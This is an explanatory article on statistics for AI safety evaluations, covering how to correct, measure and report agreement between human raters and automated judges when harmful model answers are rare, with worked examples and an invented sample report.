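In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 answers that an automated judge called StrongREJECT had flagged. They considered only 1,437 of them (22 per cent) harmful, so most of the flags were false alarms. One of the paper's attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to flag a harmless answer.

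### Correcting the measured rate

An evaluator who knows a rater's sensitivity and specificity can work back to the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Here $q$ is the measured rate. The numerator subtracts the false alarms that a harmless set would produce, and dividing by the denominator restores the differences between rates that labelling errors had shrunk. A measured rate of 5.85 per cent becomes $0.0085/0.85 = 0.01$, or 1 per cent, and 6.7 per cent becomes 2 per cent.

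Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this correction to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set labelled by both the judge and people, and treat the human labels as the truth. The calibration set can contain a much larger share of harmful answers than the test set if the judge's two error rates are the same in both.

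When harm is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. Suppose the true harm rate is 1 per cent and the evaluator assumes a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is about 2.2 per cent if specificity is really 0.94, and slightly below zero if it is really 0.96.

Such impossible results occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, which keeps them in the valid range but does not make them more accurate.

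The correction also cannot account for missed harm when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects and the judge reported none. Because the measured rate was zero, the corrected rate could not be above zero, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected rate when the error rates are themselves estimates:

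$$\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{p^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m}+\frac{(1-p)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{r}\right]$$

Suppose the evaluator has $n = 1{,}000$ answers to test and a calibration set with $m = 100$ harmful and $r = 200$ harmless answers, and the true harm rate is 1 per cent. The standard error of the estimated harm rate is then 2.0 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from zero to almost 5 per cent. About four fifths of the variance comes from estimating specificity from only 200 harmless answers.

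Edwards and colleagues found the same weakness in a survey of HIV among pregnant women in East Africa. A rapid test was positive for 5.3 per cent of the women, and the correction reduced this figure to 2.4 per cent. The standard error was 3.7 points, mostly because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 people.

It may therefore be better to use the human labels to estimate the harm rate directly, by having people count the harmful answers in a random sample. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge with unlimited test answers would be more precise than a count based on the human labels alone. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, this happens only if the true harm rate is between about 8 and 87 per cent. If the model's harm rate is below that range, an evaluator with a limited number of human labels would do better to use the direct count.

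Kappa can indicate how precise a corrected rate is. If the rater's error rates are known, the variance of the corrected rate is $q(1-q)/(nJ^2)$, where $n$ is the number of labels, $q$ is the share labelled harmful, and $J$ is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For error-free labels, the variance is $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the true rate of harm. Dividing the second variance by the first gives the formula for kappa between two equally accurate raters with independent errors. At 1 per cent harm, where kappa is 0.13, 1,000 of one rater's labels therefore measure the rate about as precisely as 130 error-free labels would.

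This also qualifies Collot and colleagues' argument that evaluators should choose judges by J rather than by an agreement coefficient. In one example, judge A catches 76 per cent of violations and passes 85 per cent of acceptable answers, while judge B catches 57 per cent and passes 92 per cent. A has the higher J. But when 1 per cent of answers are harmful, A's extra false alarms add so much noise that B would need about a tenth fewer answers to detect the same difference between two models.

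### A kappa of 0.692

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) shows how a good validation result can mislead when the same judge is used on a safer model. Said and Sani sent 480 hostile prompts in English and Hausa, a West African language, to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. An automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 64.8 per cent of the 1,440 answers unsafe.

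Two experts labelled 270 of the answers to check the judge. Said and Sani report a kappa of 0.692 between the experts and say the judge was right on 234 answers. Its "false positive rate" was 3.7 per cent and its "false negative rate" was 9.6 per cent. Of the answers it flagged, 94.4 per cent were harmful.

These percentages are enough to rebuild the counts. Said and Sani mention 26 missed violations, which is 9.6 per cent of all 270 answers, and 3.7 per cent of 270 is 10 false alarms. Any number of correct alarms from 167 to 170 fits the 94.4 per cent, but 167 also fits the kappa:

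| | Experts: harmful | Experts: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 167 | 10 |
| Judge: harmless | 26 | 67 |

These counts give a kappa of 0.692 between the judge and the experts. The published kappa may therefore measure the judge's agreement with the experts rather than the experts' agreement with each other.

By the usual definitions, the judge's false negative rate was 13.5 per cent (it missed 26 of 193 harmful answers) and its false positive rate was 13.0 per cent (it flagged 10 of 77 harmless ones). The study's description of the judge as "rarely too strict" holds only because there were so few harmless answers to flag.

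These errors have little effect on the study's own result. Correcting for them, with a sensitivity of 0.865 and a specificity of 0.870, raises the overall harm rate from 64.8 to about 70 per cent, which supports Said and Sani's view that their figure is conservative.

For a model that gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 14 per cent of answers as harmful. Only 6 per cent of the flagged answers would be harmful, compared with 94 per cent in the validation sample. Correcting the 14 per cent figure for the judge's errors would not help much, because 77 harmless answers are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. The 95 per cent interval for that rate runs from about 7 to 22 per cent, so the evaluator could not rule out that the model gave no harmful answers.

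### Using the judge on another model

This calculation assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same when the rated model changes. If they don't, equally safe models can have different measured rates. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 1 per cent of the time, and a judge catches 90 per cent of those answers. If the judge passes 95 per cent of one model's harmless answers and 98 per cent of the other's, the measured harm rates will be 5.85 and 2.88 per cent.

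A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still produce different measured rates of harm for them, even when the true rates are the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed half the time and a judge is 80 per cent accurate on each. The measured success rates are 46 and 60 per cent, because the judge misses more harm from the first system and raises more false alarms about the second.

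Several studies suggest that judges' error rates vary with the rated model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm, but rarely made that mistake with other models. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of the answers could raise a safety judge's miss rate by up to 0.24. GPT-5's partial answers could cause similar errors in a judge validated on blunt refusals, though none of these studies tested that.

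*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compares two common judges on more than five million answers. The gap between the two judges' attack success rates varied with the rated model and reached 24 per cent, even though all four models in that comparison derived from Mistral 7B.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Among these, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58 per cent of Gemma-27B's. These were difficult cases, so the low figures do not show how the classifier would perform on all of the two models' answers.

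Applying a judge's error rates for one model to another can make a comparison less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's J was 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw labels put it 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates widened that estimated deficit to 21.8 points (95 per cent interval 11.7 to 34.1).

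Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 35 points ahead. A different method starts from human labels of each model's own answers and uses the judge only to refine the estimate. It put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead. The labels were for correctness, but the arithmetic is the same for harm.

Said and Sani validated their judge on all three models together, so their table cannot show whether the judge's errors differed by model. In a separate check on 150 answers, 50 per model, GPT-4o and the Gemini judge both rated 40 per cent of Claude's answers safe. For Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o rated 18 per cent safe and the Gemini judge 26 per cent. Said and Sani interpret this gap as bias toward a related model, but it amounts to only four answers.

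### Definitions, prompts and rare harms

Raters can agree perfectly and still be using the wrong definition of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish reliability from validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. In their example, if an undesirable answer were defined as one that contains the word "hibiscus", raters would easily agree, but their labels would have nothing to do with safety.

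Definitions of harm differ in subtle ways. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. Labellers who counted only answers that posed a practical danger would find fewer harmful answers and get different error rates for the judges.

The measured rate of harm also depends on the cut-off. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both have an attack success rate of 19 per cent when every rating above 1 counts as harm. If only ratings of 3 and above count, the rates are 15 per cent for GPT-4o and 8 per cent for Claude. Each model's alpha is the same under either cut-off because it is calculated from the full set of ratings.

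The prompts may also poorly represent the danger that the evaluation is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Raters could agree on whether a model had answered such prompts, but a high jailbreak success rate would not show that the model was unsafe.

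An agreement figure cannot cover a severe harm that never appeared in the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 0.1 per cent has a 73 per cent chance of giving no harmful answers on a benchmark of 313 prompts. Even if 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

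That limit holds only if the judge recognizes every harmful answer. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3 in *What Counts as Attack Success?* If a judge with that miss rate flagged none of the 520 answers, the limit would be about 1.5 per cent.

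## How should agreement be measured and reported when harm is rare?

Many evaluators publish no chance-corrected agreement figure. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers related to evaluating AI agents and counted 26 without one. Caban's own breakdown lists another five that gave only a raw percentage of agreement, so the number should be 31. Caban picked the papers to cover particular kinds of failure, so neither number measures how common the omission is in the field. Some of the 26 had no raters to compare, such as SWE-bench, which grades a model's code by running tests.

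Reporting standards for AI evaluations cover agreement, but not in enough detail to interpret it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. If people grade the answers, developers meet the minimum by stating whether agreement was high and earn full credit by adding a statistic such as kappa or alpha. If they use an automated grader, they should state whether anyone checked it against people or another grader. They should also disclose how much refusals affected the test. But the list omits how often the graders used each label, and without that readers can't tell whether a low alpha comes from careless grading or rare labels.

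Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied this standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025. Each report was scored on its best-documented test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. They left out red teaming, so their comparison doesn't show how developers report agreement on harm labels.

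Government guidance is less specific. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to check automated judges against people on a "representative sample" and lists agreement between raters as something they may consider. It excludes red teaming too. The network's companion post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends confidence intervals and disclosure of any human checks, but names no agreement statistic.

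A representative sample works badly when harm is rare. In McCaslin and colleagues' example wording, experts regrade a random 192 of 1,920 answers. If 1 per cent of a model's answers were harmful, such a sample would contain about two harmful ones on average, with roughly a one in seven chance of containing none.

Medical researchers have had a fuller standard since 2011, when Kottner and colleagues published the guidelines behind the *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021). Researchers who follow it name the populations of both subjects and raters. In a harm study, the subjects are one model's answers to one set of prompts, so an agreement figure is incomplete unless the evaluator names the model.

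### Cut-offs that penalize safe models

Caban proposes a higher minimum alpha when the scores have greater consequences: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether a developer may deploy a model. The 0.67 minimum is Krippendorff's limit for tentative conclusions, and the other two are Caban's own suggestions.

If an evaluator applied the 0.70 threshold to each of Van Doren and Ford's four models separately, rater agreement would pass for GPT-4o and Qwen VL Plus and narrowly fail for Pixtral 12B. It would fall far short for Claude Sonnet 3.5, the least harmful of the four, although by the earlier estimate the raters disagreed on its answers roughly as rarely as on GPT-4o's.

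To reach the same kappa on a very safe model, raters must make even fewer false alarms. Suppose two raters each catch 90 per cent of harmful answers and need a kappa of 0.70. They can each wrongly flag one harmless answer in 16 if the model gives harmful answers half the time, but only about one in 400 if it does so 1 per cent of the time.

Caban argues that when raters miss the threshold, researchers should conclude that they have not adequately defined what they are measuring. That may be right for the psychiatrists' ratings of "boundaries" in a study Caban cites. But even a well-defined scale can produce a low alpha if nearly all the answers belong at one end.

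For the survey, Caban and three AI models judged whether each of the 55 papers had used its agreement statistic properly, and their own alpha of 0.536 missed the lowest threshold. Caban disclosed this and gave the range of misuse rates across the four raters, 61 to 84 per cent, instead of a single figure. Harm evaluators could do the same by publishing the harm rate that each rater's labels would give. That range would show how much the result depends on the choice of rater, which a pass mark for alpha does not.

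### Publishing the counts

The easiest remedy is to publish the full cross-tabulation of labels for each rated model. With two raters and yes/no labels, this table has four counts. With more raters, the evaluator can list how many answers were labeled harmful by no raters, by one, by two and so on, along with each rater's total number of harmful labels.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, recommend this after auditing 24 papers on automated judges. They also show why printing more coefficients doesn't help. On yes/no labels, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations and the phi and Matthews coefficients are all the same number. Swapping the judge's labels with the human labels changes neither that number nor kappa, so none of these figures can show whether the judge misses harm or raises false alarms, but the counts can. If one label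 never occurs, Rao and Callison-Burch advise printing the counts and marking the undefined coefficients as not applicable, rather than entering a zero or dropping the result.

Some harm studies already do part of this. *What Counts as Attack Success?* reports the number of missed successes and false alarms beside each kappa, but its table combines the two rated models, which had 48 successful attacks in 1,040 answers between them. Ford and colleagues report label counts for each model.

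Publishing counts takes almost no effort and carries little risk, because the evaluator already has them and they reveal no dangerous content. Readers can use them to calculate whichever agreement coefficient they prefer, but the counts cannot make up for a shortage of harmful answers.

### Agreement on each label

In the second of their 1990 articles, Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting agreement separately for each label. Agreement on "harmful" is the share of "harmful" labels that the other rater matched, which also approximates alpha when harm is rare. Agreement on "harmless" is the share of "harmless" labels that the other rater matched, which is $2b/(2b+d)$ if both raters call $b$ answers harmless and disagree on $d$.

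Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time. The earlier pair of raters, who catch 90 per cent of harmful answers and pass 95 per cent of harmless ones, would score 0.18 for agreement on "harmful" and 0.95 for agreement on "harmless". The 0.18 shows that they rarely flag the same answers. Neither figure corrects for chance. Two people who flagged answers at the same rate without reading them would score 0.06 and 0.94, so the 0.95 is only slightly above chance. Agreement on "harmful" also varies a lot from sample to sample when there are few harmful labels.

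In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) encountered the problem that these figures address. They had five AI judges sort 6,675 prompts by whether each asked for working malicious code or for harmful knowledge. The labels describe prompts rather than answers, but in four of the eight prompt sets they were as lopsided as the labels for a very safe model's answers, with the majority of judges choosing "code" for more than 99 per cent of the prompts. On those four sets, Fleiss' kappa was between -0.081 and -0.006, while observed agreement ranged from 0.850 to 0.989. Young and Moody flagged these kappas as degenerate and treated observed agreement as the proper summary.

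Flagging the kappas was sensible, but observed agreement hides too much. In a set of 160 prompts called RedCode, the judges were unanimous on 100 and split four to one on the other 60. No two judges chose "knowledge" for the same prompt, so agreement on that label was zero, while agreement on "code" was 0.92. The overall observed agreement of 0.850 hides the lack of agreement on "knowledge". It is also slightly below the 0.861 expected from judges who voted at random with the same frequencies.

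Young and Moody suggest, as a candidate rule, flagging any set in which one label makes up more than 95 per cent of the majority verdicts. Kappa falls gradually as one label comes to dominate, rather than failing suddenly at that threshold. Majority verdicts can also hide minority labels. In RedCode, "knowledge" received 7.5 per cent of the individual votes but was not the majority verdict on any prompt.

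### Adding harmful answers to the test

Krippendorff advises researchers to choose reliability samples in which every category occurs often enough to test, even if some categories are rare in the full data. For harm labels, this means giving raters a sample with a larger share of harmful answers than the full data has.

Suppose raters label 100 answers that experts have confirmed as harmful and 100 confirmed as harmless. If the raters identify 90 of the harmful answers, their estimated sensitivity is 90 per cent, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. A random sample of 200 answers from a model that is harmful 1 per cent of the time would contain about two harmful answers, too few to estimate sensitivity. If every panel labels the same set of this kind, a fixed cut-off for agreement also becomes fairer, because the mix of answers no longer depends on the rated model.

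To estimate agreement on the model's own answers, the evaluator has to weight the harmful and harmless groups in the enriched set back to their true shares. Enrichment lets the evaluator measure the raters' skill more precisely, but it does not raise the safe model's agreement coefficient.

Using an even mix of harmful and harmless answers has other drawbacks. Harmful answers borrowed from a weaker model may be more blatant than those a safe model produces, which may make raters look better than they are. Raters may also apply a different standard when harm is common, as participants did in Levari and colleagues' experiments. An even mix also leaves fewer harmless answers for estimating the false alarm rate, which matters most when an evaluator corrects a low harm rate.

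An evaluator can use an automated judge to screen the model's own answers instead of borrowing others. Raters then label every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. Each sampled answer is weighted by the number of unflagged answers it represents, and these weights can become large. If raters read 200 of 9,400 unflagged answers, each one they label harmful counts as 47 answers, so a single mistaken label can distort the estimate.

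### Refusals and missing verdicts

Raters should record refusal in its own yes/no field, and the evaluator should count refusals as harmless when calculating agreement on harm. Readers can then see whether raters disagreed about harm or only about what counts as a refusal, which they can't tell from Van Doren and Ford's published alphas.

A separate field for refusals needs a careful definition. Al-Kaswan and colleagues' labellers agreed closely overall, but differed over how helpful an answer must be to count as harmless help rather than a refusal. The AAIMES Network warns that an automated judge can systematically miscount refusals, and suggests that people spot-check its labels.

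Automated judges may also fail to give a verdict. The company hosting one of Young and Moody's judges blocked 123 of the prompts, 115 of them from a single set of 520. The kappa of 0.910 for that set therefore covers only the 405 prompts that all five judges labelled. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that an evaluator measures something different depending on whether they drop missing verdicts, count them as negative or keep them as a third label. Evaluators should say which method they used and how many verdicts were missing.

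### Intervals, experts and statistical models

Bootstrap intervals show how much an agreement coefficient depends on a few cases. If several answers share a prompt, the evaluator should resample whole prompts. One misunderstanding of a prompt can affect the labels on every answer to it, so resampling answers individually makes the interval too narrow.

Resampling requires only computing time, but it cannot supply cases that are missing from the original data. The 95 per cent interval for RedCode's kappa runs from -0.099 to -0.064. It is narrow because the original data had no case where two judges agreed on "knowledge", so no resample could contain one. The interval doesn't show how the judges would perform on a set with more requests for knowledge.

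Expert adjudication can estimate the raters' sensitivity and specificity on the model's own answers. The experts need to review a random sample of the answers that every rater passed, as well as the disputed ones, because otherwise they won't find harm that all the raters missed. This takes a lot of expert time, and experts may disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) questions the usual practice of merging several human ratings into one correct label when the criteria allow more than one reasonable rating. Evaluators should therefore let experts mark an answer as undecidable and report how often they did.

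Without experts, an evaluator can fit a latent-class model, which treats the true label as unknown and estimates the harm rate and each rater's error rates from the pattern of votes. Three raters can produce eight patterns of yes/no votes, and because the patterns' shares add up to 1, only seven of the shares are independent. The simplest model has seven unknowns (the harm rate, three sensitivities and three specificities), so the data cannot also test its assumption that raters err independently. A fourth rater gives fifteen independent shares for nine unknowns, which allows some checking, but the model still cannot detect a mistake that all the raters share.

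Mixed-effects models separate the sources of variation. The US standards agency NIST used them in its AI 800-3 report to analyse 22 AI models' results on three benchmarks and to estimate how difficult each question was. Those benchmarks had answer keys, but harm ratings depend on raters' judgment, so an evaluator would add terms for each rater's general strictness and for how that strictness changes with the model being rated. When a rated model gives few harmful answers, these estimates will be imprecise and may depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions.

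### A sample report for a heavily refusing model

In this invented example, two trained raters, A and B, independently label a model's answers to 2,000 hostile prompts, one per prompt, without knowing which model wrote them.

| | B: refusal | B: other harmless | B: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refusal | 1,520 | 30 | 0 | 1,550 |
| A: other harmless | 34 | 370 | 12 | 416 |
| A: harmful | 0 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
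| Total | 1,554 | 410 | 36 | 2,000 |

Experts then review all 46 answers that either rater called harmful and a random sample of 400 of the 1,954 that neither did. All intervals are approximate, at the 95 per cent level.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Measured harm rate | A 1.7%, B 1.8% |
| Observed agreement on harm, refusals counted as harmless | 98.9% |
| Agreement on "harmful" | 0.69 (0.55 to 0.80) |
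| Agreement on "harmless" | 0.99 |
| Alpha for harm | 0.68 (0.54 to 0.80) |
| Agreement on refusal | 96.8%, alpha 0.91 |
| Expert review of the 46 flagged answers | 31 harmful |
| Expert review of 400 unflagged answers | 1 harmful |
| Estimated harm rate in the 2,000 answers | 1.8% (1.6% to 2.9%) |
| Estimated sensitivity | A 72%, B 75% |
| Estimated specificity | Above 99% for both |
| Separate test on 100 harmful answers from other models | A caught 88, B caught 91 |

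The alpha of 0.68 misses Caban's threshold for safety scoring, but its interval includes both 0.67 and 0.70 and reaches 0.80, so the data don't show which of the three thresholds the raters meet. The raters disagreed about refusal 64 times and about harm only 22 times, and none of the 64 refusal disagreements affects the harm rate. Refusals inflate observed agreement on harm but barely change alpha. If the evaluator drops every answer that either rater called a refusal, observed agreement falls to 94.7 per cent and alpha is 0.66.

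Both raters seem to have caught a larger share of the harmful answers from other models than of this model's own, perhaps because the borrowed answers were more obviously harmful. The estimates of sensitivity depend heavily on the one harmful answer that the experts found among the 400. That one answer suggests about five in the full set, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to 27. The raters may have caught about 85 per cent of the harm or less than half of it, and the evaluator can reduce this uncertainty only by having experts read more of the answers that both raters passed.
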